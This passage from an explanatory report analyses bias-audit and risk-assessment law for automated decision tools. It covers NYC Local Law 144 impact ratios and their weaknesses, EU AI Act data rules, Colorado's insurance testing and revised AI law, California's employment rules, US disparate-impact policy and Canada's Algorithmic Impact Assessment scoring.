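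| Group | Applicants | Above median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio | Ratio without the smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 450 | 240 | 53.3% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Asian | 200 | 102 | 51.0% | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Black | 200 | 90 | 45.0% | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 135 | 59 | 43.7% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 15 | 9 | 60.0% | 1.00 | left out |

The highest scoring rate of any group is 60%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. Two groups have ratios below 0.8, which is generally treated as evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule.

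But the auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders are 1.5% of these applicants. Excluding them lowers the highest rate to 53.3%, so every remaining group's ratio rises and none is below 0.8, even though the tool and its scores haven't changed. The summary must still give the excluded group's numbers and the auditor's reason for leaving it out, so a reader could recalculate the ratios with that group included.

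The exclusion has a sound statistical basis. If one fewer of those 15 people had scored above the median, their rate would have been 53.3%, the same as for white applicants. One person's score should not decide whether a tool looks biased against 335 others. One person can also change a low ratio. In the department's example of a selection tool, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. They made up 17 of the 2,571 applicants, and the tool selected seven of them. One more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. But the 2% rule means that the smallest groups can go without a ratio every year, however poorly they fare. A percentage threshold also makes little sense for a large employer, because an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 in a pool of 100,000 applicants.

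A harder problem is that the required calculation checks only who scores in the upper half, and few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose this employer interviews the 100 applicants with the highest scores, of whom 56 are white and 11 are Black. That is 12.4% of the white applicants and 5.5% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.44, which the required calculation would not reveal. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure gaps at every point in the range of scores, since employers set different cut-offs for the same tool.

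### Whose data the auditor uses

The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use. These may come from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on an audit of pooled records if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool.

Pooling can hide a gap. In this example, employer A's use of a tool clearly disadvantages women, but A is much smaller than B.

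| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 0.96 |

Employer A may post the 0.96 ratio on its website, and a woman applying there has no way to find out about the 0.60 ratio.

Pooling can also create a gap between women and men that neither employer has on its own. Suppose employer C selects 10% of its applicants, who are 800 women and 200 men, and employer D selects 50% of its applicants, who are 200 women and 800 men. Each employer selects women and men at the same rate. Together they select 180 of 1,000 women and 420 of 1,000 men, a ratio of 0.43. The gap arises entirely because most of the women applied to the employer with the lower selection rate. An auditor could avoid both errors by publishing each employer's ratio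 next to the pooled one, but the rule does not require it.

Allowing pooling still makes sense, because a firm that hires 20 people a year will never have enough records to calculate a meaningful ratio for each of 14 categories.

If there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which means any data that isn't historical. The department has not defined statistical significance or set requirements for test data, and requires only that the summary explain where the data came from. It forbids auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, for example from their names, so an employer that never asks applicants for this information must rely on other employers' records or on test data.

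### What the published audits show

Wright and colleagues did the first systematic search for audits after the law took effect. Their investigators checked 391 employers and, according to the summary in Gerchick and colleagues, found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports, 96% were above 0.8. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that decides its tool is not covered does not have to post anything. They called this "null compliance".

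Gerchick and colleagues then tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Because the city keeps no central collection, six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, by 11 auditors. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published an audit, although an industry survey found that more than 98% of them use software to handle applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the difference between the two figures is only an upper limit on evasion.

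Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier study, whose 13 reports had about 30 ratios each. If 4% of ratios are low, that comes to roughly one per report. The 53% figure does not show that half the tools are biased, because with so many ratios and some very small groups, a fair tool will sometimes produce a low ratio by chance. Comparisons of men with women alone, which involve the largest groups, never gave a ratio below 0.8. However, in 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate less than four fifths of the rate for a white group, which deserves a closer look.

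More worryingly, auditors lacked the race or sex of some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing data could shift a group's selection rate. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* known members of a group, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*). The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them all.

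For example, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.90, and that the sex of 40 more applicants is unknown. If all 40 were women and none were selected, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 140, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If all 40 were women and all were selected, the rate would be 85 ÷ 140, or 61%, and the ratio would be 1.21. Across the published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. The researchers call this assumption extreme. When they instead divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. That is still too many for a reader to assume that a published ratio of 0.85 or 0.90 is accurate.

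Some audits did not really examine the tool. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. In at least one, the auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so such an audit would give any tool a good result. Another audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

Many reports also lacked basic information. In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. In 54%, an impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. This can happen when an auditor leaves a small group out of the comparison but still prints its ratio. In the worked example above, the Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander ratio would then be 1.13. Without explanation, several employers posted what appeared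 to be the same results for the same tool, probably because the auditor had pooled their data.

Yearly renewal was also inconsistent. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools.

Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group that had criticised the law's audits before the study. But the team published its data and code, and anyone can check most of its figures against the audits.

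### The Comptroller's report

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, concluded in a December 2025 report that the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 was "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in two years, according to a company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, to complain about hiring tools. The operators misdirected nine of 12 calls, so those complaints never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

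Better call handling would probably not have produced many more complaints. The department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but applicants usually don't know that a tool was used if the employer posted no audit and gave no notice, so the worst violations are the least likely to be reported.

The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed. They found at least 17 possible violations, where the department had found one problem. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own written enforcement procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

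The department has not confirmed the 17 potential violations. Even so, the comparison probably understates the problem, because the department chose the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published an audit and so had made some effort to comply. The lists were compiled at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Neither check covered employers that posted nothing.

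In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The first claim is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, train staff, monitor whether employers renew their audits and, where useful, ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller's staff had found. Timko and Schmidt, who describe these refusals, work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and gains from stricter enforcement. However, their account suggests that employers can still avoid an audit without much risk, which is unlikely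 to help the firm sell audits.

### What changed in 2026

The main change in 2026 was in the department's leadership and resources. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division for investigations that depend on data, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026). The law firm's briefing advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's plan for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws.

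With more staff, the department would lose its main excuse for waiting for complaints. An analytics team could, for instance, automatically collect audits from employers' websites and flag those more than a year old. But the department has to divide its attention between hiring tools and Levine's early priorities, which included personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

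The duties stayed the same. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no new rule in August 2026. It explained how to complain online without an account and listed the three failures that people can report: no audit, no summary and no notice. It still stated that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them, but does not change what private employers must do.

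### Disputes over the law's design

Better enforcement would not settle complaints about the law's requirements. Critics object first that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Employers have reason to decide that it doesn't, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected candidate who sues. The reply is that people initially decide for themselves how most laws apply to them, that an employer that decides wrongly is liable for every day it uses the tool, and that a broad definition would cover trivial software. This reply would be convincing if anyone checked employers' decisions. Without such checks, outsiders can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law. The city could fix this at little cost by requiring employers that use automated screening but claim an exemption to file a short explanation. Gerchick and colleagues go further and propose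 that employers register an audit with the authorities before using a covered tool.

The required calculations leave out age and disability, although discrimination on both grounds is common in hiring. One argument for covering only sex and race is that many employers already hold data on them in standard categories. Disability is harder to measure this way because many applicants won't disclose one, and a single ratio for all disabled people could hide the fact that a video interview tool works well for wheelchair users but fails people with a speech impairment. Individual accommodations may help disabled applicants more than a statistic would. The case for leaving out age is weaker, since age groups are easy to define and often large. American employers tend to avoid asking applicants their age for fear of discrimination claims, but a law could require them to collect it separately for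 the auditor. The city's requirements are only a minimum, so auditors can add other traits, but Gerchick and colleagues found that almost none did.

The audit also does not test how well a tool picks candidates. A tool that chose people at random from a large pool would get ratios close to 1.00. One commenter on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's draft rule made the related point that an audit based only on impact ratios treats every difference between groups as bias. Supporters of the law can answer that its purpose is to reveal unequal outcomes, and that employers have their own reasons to avoid tools that don't work. But an employer may not notice that a tool doesn't work, because it rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Accuracy matters most when a ratio is low. If a warehouse's lifting test has a ratio of 0.6 for women, it matters whether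 the test predicts who can do the job safely. The employer may have to answer that question in a discrimination case under US law, but the published audit gives candidates no information to help them judge it beforehand.

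## Duties to prevent and correct bias

New York City imposes a duty to measure bias. Employers must publish the figures, but they may keep using a tool whatever the figures are. Other laws go further. Some impose a duty to take reasonable steps, which a company fulfils by doing what a careful company would do to find and reduce bias, even if some remains. Others impose a duty to achieve a result, under which a company that discriminates has broken the law however careful it was.

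A duty of result rarely forbids every gap between groups. Under US employment law, an employer whose test rejects more women than men can defend the test by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The women can still win if they show that the employer refused to adopt another test that would work as well and reject fewer of them.

| Law | Duty | What a company must do | Status in December 2026 |
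|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Measure | Have an outsider calculate impact ratios each year | In force |
| EU AI Act, bias provisions | Reasonable steps | Examine data for bias and take suitable measures | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Colorado, insurance statute | Result | Avoid unfair discrimination | In force |
| Colorado, insurance governance rule | Reasonable steps | Run a system for finding and correcting race discrimination | In force |
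| Colorado, insurance testing rule | Measure, then correct | Estimate race and compare approvals and premiums | Draft |
| Colorado, general AI law | None of the three | Give notice, explanations and human review | Applies from January 2027 |
| California, employment rules | Result | Avoid discriminatory tools; testing counts as evidence | In force |

### Europe's rules on data and feedback loops

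Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or sell it under their own name. They must examine their training and test data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be representative enough of the people and places the system is intended for.

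The article doesn't specify a measure of bias or a maximum gap. One provider could compare selection rates and another true positive rates, and they could reach opposite conclusions about the same data without breaking the rule.

Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs shape its later inputs. Suppose districts A and B have the same number of welfare claimants, and 5% in each are committing fraud. An office checks 700 people in A and 300 in B, and finds 35 cases in A and 15 in B. A system that allocates next year's checks in proportion to these findings will again send 70% of them to A. Those checks will tend to find more cases in A, which will seem to justify the split even though the fraud rates are equal. The provider could break the loop by reserving some checks for randomly chosen claimants and using the results to estimate the fraud rate in each district.

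Providers of systems that keep learning after sale must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. That wording may not cover a model that the provider retrains by hand once a year, but the provider would still have to examine the new training data under Article 10.

### Permission to use sensitive data

Checking whether a loan model treats ethnic groups differently requires knowing or estimating the applicants' ethnicity. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally forbids companies to process such "special categories" of data, which also include health, religion and political opinions, but not sex or age. The original AI Act made an exception for bias checks, but only for providers of high-risk systems.

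The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened that exception in July 2026 to include providers of other AI systems and models, as well as deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. According to its preamble, this was because deployers can introduce bias through the way they use a system, and because systems outside the high-risk category, such as tools that score applications for public permits, can also do harm.

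The new provision, the European Union's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*, allows processing only as far as it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. A company must meet six conditions:

- It cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
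- It gives access only to authorised people, who have a duty of confidentiality, and documents that access.
- It does not let other parties receive or see the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

To test the loan model without using anyone's real ethnicity, a bank could invent pairs of applicants who differ only in having a German or a Turkish name. But this test won't show whether the model rejects real applicants of Turkish origin more often because of where they live or work, so the bank would have a good case for using real ethnicity data to find out. The EU's data protection bodies advised in January 2026 that the necessity test stay strict, National Law Review reported, and the final text follows that advice.

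Some of the safeguards make outside checks harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would prevent an independent auditor from seeing the data, so the auditor would have to rely on the company's own calculations. Once the company has deleted the data, nobody can rerun the test on the same people.

The amendment allows companies to look for bias but does not require them to, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out. Only providers of high-risk systems have that duty, under Article 10. Other companies have poor incentives to test, because they may break data protection law if they do it carelessly and take no risk under that law if they never test.

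### Colorado's test for insurers

Colorado's insurance regulator has tried to make up for missing data on race by estimating it. The Colorado General Assembly's *C.R.S. Section 10-3-1104.9*, the underlying statute, forbids insurers to use outside data about consumers, such as credit scores and court records, or algorithms that rely on such data, in ways that discriminate unfairly. Discrimination is unfair if the data correlate with a protected trait, the outcome is disproportionately bad for people with that trait, and the harm exceeds what losses, costs and other insurance reasons can reasonably explain. The statute does not require insurers to ask customers their race.

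The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires life, car and health insurers that use outside data to take reasonable steps against race discrimination. They must have policies for detecting and correcting it, board oversight, an inventory of models and data sources, and yearly reviews. An officer signs a yearly report of at most ten pages, and an insurer that cannot attest to compliance must file a corrective action plan. The regulation covers only race, although the statute also protects sex, religion, disability and other traits. Unlike New York's audit summaries, the reports are confidential, and policyholders can't use them as evidence in a private lawsuit.

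The regulation relies on a separate rule to specify the test. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, which the regulator published in 2023 for life insurers, sets out these steps:

1. **Estimate race.** The insurer uses names and addresses to classify applicants as Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander or white.
2. **Compare approvals.** A regression, a statistical model that separates the effects of several factors, compares each group's approval rate with that of white applicants. The insurer may adjust for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. It goes to step 4 if the difference is statistically significant (a p-value below 0.05) and is at least five percentage points.
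3. **Compare premiums.** A second regression compares the price per $1,000 of cover. The insurer goes to step 4 if the difference from white customers is significant and the group pays at least 5% more than the average for all policies.
4. **Find the cause.** The insurer models its decisions twice using all its variables, first without race and then with it. If the weight on any outside-data variable changes, the draft treats that variable as unfairly discriminatory.
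5. **Correct it.** The insurer must immediately take reasonable steps to fix the problem and test whether they worked.

The method in step 1 is called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts for first name and address:

Weight for each race = share of that race among people with the surname × frequency of the first name in that race × share of that race living in the area

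Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black. The applicant's first name is twice as common among white people as among Black people, and their neighbourhood is home to four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. The weights are 0.60 × 2 × 1 = 1.2 for white and 0.40 × 1 × 4 = 1.6 for Black, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.6 ÷ 2.8, or 57%. The draft enters each race in the regression as a yes-or-no variable, so an insurer would probably count this applicant as Black. That would be wrong for 43% of applicants like this one.

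Such errors can hide a gap. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 82% of Black applicants, an eight-point gap. If a fifth of the people in each estimated group really belong to the other, and the errors are unrelated to approval, the measured rates are 88.4% and 83.6%. The measured gap is then 4.8 points, and the insurer can stop testing. New York City's ban on guessing race avoids such errors but leaves many applicants unclassified.

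The premium test has a similar weakness, because a large group raises the average that the insurer compares it with. If half the customers are Hispanic and pay $2.10 per $1,000, and the other half are white and pay $1.95, Hispanic customers pay 7.7% more than white customers but only 3.7% more than the average, so the insurer again stops testing.

Step 4 is too strict. Adding race to a model almost always changes the weight on a correlated variable at least slightly, and the draft sets no minimum for that change. The draft also omits the statute's criterion of whether the variable reflects real differences in losses. An insurer that reached this step might have to remove nearly every piece of outside data, even data that predicted deaths well.

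Insurers must have procedures for correcting whatever the official test finds, but the regulator has not adopted the draft or any other test. In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports but expected test results after that. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a new version in June 2026 removed the end date and also covered car and health insurers.

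### What is left of Colorado's general AI law

Colorado has also dropped a broader duty. Its general AI law of 2024 would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but it never took effect. After a federal lawsuit, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it in summer 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). The governor signed a replacement in May 2026 that omits the duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law applies from January 2027 unless a challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

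The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public services. A deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to give them a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The person can then have inaccurate data corrected and ask for a human review, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, access to the main evidence and the authority to overrule the tool. Developers must give deployers information about the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations.

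The law doesn't require anyone to test for bias. A rejected rental applicant can learn that a score counted against her and ask a person to review the decision, but she can't learn whether the tool rejects Black applicants twice as often as white ones, because nobody has to measure that.

Discrimination remains illegal under Colorado's older laws, and following the new law is no defence. Courts can hold both developers and deployers liable in proportion to their fault, and a contract generally can't shift one company's liability for its own discrimination to the other. But only the attorney general can enforce the new law's duties to give notice, explanations and reviews, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two fifths of one full-time post. The new law treats insurers covered by the insurance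 statute as compliant in their insurance business.

### California: testing as evidence

California's employment rules forbid employers from using automated systems that discriminate on a protected ground such as race, gender or disability. The rules took effect in October 2025, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant in a dispute. Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace* quotes the relevant factors: the quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the testing, its results and the employer's response to them. Employers must keep data from these systems for at least four years.

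Lawyers disagree about what this means. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025), in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, write that the rules "require" testing. National Law Review describes the clause as a new affirmative defence, a ground on which an employer can avoid liability. Proskauer's *California's New AI Employment Regulations Are Set to Go Into Effect* (2025) describes the rules as largely restating existing law. The wording best fits Proskauer's reading, because it makes testing relevant to a claim without requiring employers to test or protecting those that do. Bloomberg Government's headline, *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits*, may still be close to the truth in practice, because an employer that cannot show it tested starts a dispute at a disadvantage.

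An employer's response to a test can matter more than the test itself. Suppose two employers each find an impact ratio of 0.70 for women. One changes its tool, tests again and gets 0.90, which gives it useful evidence of care. The other files the report and keeps using the same tool, so a rejected applicant has proof that the employer knew about the problem. Under this rule, an employer can no longer protect itself by not testing, but one that doesn't intend to act on the results may still prefer not to test.

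### Four ways to reduce a gap

A company that finds a gap can change the data, the training, the threshold or the use of the tool.

Reweighting makes some past examples count for more in training. Suppose an employer's records contain 100 men, of whom it hired 60, and 100 women, of whom it hired 30. The overall hiring rate is 45%, so each hired woman gets a weight of 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5 and each hired man a weight of 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. Each rejected man gets a weight of 1.38 and each rejected woman 0.79. Both groups now have a weighted hiring rate of 45%. Reweighting takes little work and doesn't change the rest of the software, but if part of the original difference reflected real qualifications, the model will predict less accurately. Balancing the data also doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the groups equally. In the German credit test of India's fairness score, it made the gap in false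 positive rates larger.

A developer can instead add a penalty for unequal treatment to the quantity that the training process minimises:

Total to minimise = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

When λ, the weight on the penalty, is zero, the model is trained only for accuracy. A higher λ usually narrows the chosen gap in the training data but increases the error. The developer has to choose which gap to penalise, and a model trained for equal selection rates may still have unequal true positive rates. Results can also differ for people outside the training data, so the company has to test the finished model.

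Moving the threshold requires no retraining. If a tool selects everyone with a score above 70, lowering the cut-off to 60 for everyone often brings the groups' selection rates closer together, but it also selects more unqualified people. Setting different cut-offs for different groups closes the gap more precisely but may be illegal.

The last option is to change how the tool is used. An employer might stop using it for jobs where it performs badly, drop a questionable variable, or use the score only to decide who gets an interview. This takes staff time, and interviewers have their own biases, so the employer should measure the gap again after the interviews.

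### The trouble with group-specific cut-offs

Suppose an employer has 80 jobs and 200 applicants, 100 from each of two racial groups. The tool that scores applicants is equally accurate for both groups, meaning that people with similar scores are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they belong to.

| Score | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B | Share qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
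| 80 or more | 30 | 10 | 90% |
| 70–79 | 20 | 20 | 70% |
| 60–69 | 20 | 20 | 40% |
| Below 60 | 30 | 50 | 10% |

With a single cut-off of 70, the employer selects 50 people from group A and 30 from group B. It could select 40 from each by setting the cut-off at 75 for A and 65 for B (assuming applicants and qualifications are spread evenly within each band).

| | One cut-off | Two cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
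| Impact ratio for group B | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qualified people among the 80 selected | 64 | 61 |
| True positive rate, group A | 79% | 65% |
| True positive rate, group B | 64% | 75% |

The impact ratio becomes perfect, but three fewer qualified applicants are hired, and the gap in true positive rates goes from 15 points in favour of group A to 10 points in favour of group B. An applicant from group A with a score of 74 also loses to one from group B with a score of 65, purely because of race.

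In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race-norming", in which public employment offices ranked job seekers' test scores only against those of their own racial group. An illegal practice could therefore produce a perfect impact ratio in a New York audit, and the required figures would not show it.

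An employer can break the law even without using separate cut-offs. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was race discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the results. But the court accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to all races.

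That distinction favours corrections early in development. Choosing a better definition of success or removing an irrelevant variable changes the test for everyone. The law is not settled on reweighting data by race, because the finished model applies one rule to all applicants but the developer used race to build it. Opponents can argue that reweighting alters the results on the basis of race, while supporters can argue that it repairs flawed data before anyone has a score to lose.

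The safest correction in the example is to interview everyone who scores 60 or more. That is 70 people from group A and 50 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.71 at that stage. The employer applies the same cutoff to both groups, and an additional 16 qualified people get interviews. But it has to interview 120 people for 80 jobs, and the gap between the groups doesn't close completely.

European law also restricts automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically favoured women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because the employer still had to consider each man's individual circumstances. A scoring tool that gives one group a fixed bonus looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*. The permission to process sensitive data to find and correct bias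 does not authorise treating individuals differently.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In the United States, the impact ratios in an audit matter legally mainly because of disparate-impact law, under which a neutral practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms one group without a good enough reason. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcing this law. That September the EEOC moved to close pending complaints based on disparate impact alone. In December the Justice Department removed the concept from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

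Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants over 40 to bring a nationwide collective claim that Workday's screening software disadvantages them. But a rejected applicant normally gets an employer's records only after filing a lawsuit, and has to pay for the statistical analysis, while the EEOC can demand the records during an investigation.

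Supporters of the retreat argue that liability without intent is unfair and pushes employers to manage their numbers by race. An employer that fears a lawsuit over a ratio of 0.60 has a motive to do what the two cut-offs did. Defenders of disparate-impact law reply that a low ratio alone does not make an employer liable, since the employer can justify a test that is job-related. They also cite cases like *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company required high-school diplomas for jobs that people without diplomas were already doing well. The requirement excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the Supreme Court held that it was illegal whatever the company had intended.

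The concern about racial balancing is reasonable, but the 1991 act already forbids its most direct form, and an employer can comply by proving that its tool works or switching to one that does less harm. The defenders' argument is also stronger for AI than for the tests of 1971, because a model can learn from old hiring records that a postcode or an employment gap predicts rejection, and reproduce the pattern without anyone intending it. A law that covered only intentional discrimination would miss most of the bias that these audits can find.

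## Risk assessment: questionnaires, risk files and pass marks

A risk assessment covers any harm a system could cause, while a bias test can detect only the harm it was built to measure. Canada has its federal departments fill in a questionnaire that produces a score. The European Union requires companies to keep a file on a system's risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. China sets tests with pass marks.

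The following hypothetical case is hard to assess under any of the three approaches. A vendor sells a tool that accurately lists the documents missing from benefit applications. A benefits office starts to treat a long list as a sign of fraud, and stops those claimants' payments until an investigator has looked at the case. The tool hasn't changed, but people who move house often or are too ill to chase paperwork now lose their income.

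### Canada's questionnaire

A Canadian federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses an automated system to make or support a decision about a client. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department does to reduce the risk. The example questions below come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

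| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Does the programme serve groups that face barriers to equality? |
| System | 9 | 17 | Is there a non-automated alternative if the system fails? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Is the algorithm difficult to explain? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does the decision concern health, social assistance or employment? |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | How long could the effects last, and can anyone reverse them? |
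| Data | 16 | 55 | Are there biases in the training data that could lead to discrimination? |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Did the department consult the clients most affected? |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | Can clients challenge the decision? |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** | |

The points from the risk areas add up to the raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), it may deduct 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four levels the system is assigned.

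The department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the second version. The secretariat recommends having a team with expertise in the service, the data and the software fill it in, and tells departments to be ready to show supporting documents.

### Scoring the benefits tool

The government's questionnaire does not show how many points each answer carries, so the points below are assumed. The first column gives the points for the tool as sold, and the second gives the points for the same tool once the office uses it to flag fraud.

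| Area | Lists missing documents | Flags fraud | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Decision | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Impact | 14 | 34 | 52 |
| Data | 27 | 28 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **71** | **96** | **169** |
| **Percentage** | **42%** | **57%** | |
| **Level** | **II** | **III** | |

The new use moves the tool up a level. The table below shows what each level requires. The peer review rules come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and the rest come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025, mainly to strengthen transparency, testing and senior officials' accountability, according to its page *Progress on AI in government*.

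| Level | Score | Peer review | Notice to clients | Who may decide | Who approves the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None | The system alone | No special approval |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | The system alone | No special approval |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and published details of the system | A human makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
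| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts, with separate reports | Notice and published details of the system | A human makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Some duties apply at every level, including getting legal advice, testing for unintended bias, monitoring results and providing information on how to challenge a decision. Higher levels require more staff training and more detailed explanations to clients.

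At Level III the office could not let the tool stop payments by itself, but the level depends on the mitigation score. The fraud flag keeps its raw score of 96 with 61 mitigation points, while a 62nd point lowers the score to 81.6, or 48%. That is Level II, where the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision. Rewarding mitigation makes sense, but a single point shouldn't determine whether software may cut off someone's income when the tool and the harm it can do to a claimant are the same in both cases.

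Similarly, the weights mean that a well-built system with good data can do serious harm and still get a moderate score. The impact area carries 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the data area. A system with every possible point for impact and for the type of decision, and none elsewhere, would score 36% and reach only Level II, although no real system would have this pattern.

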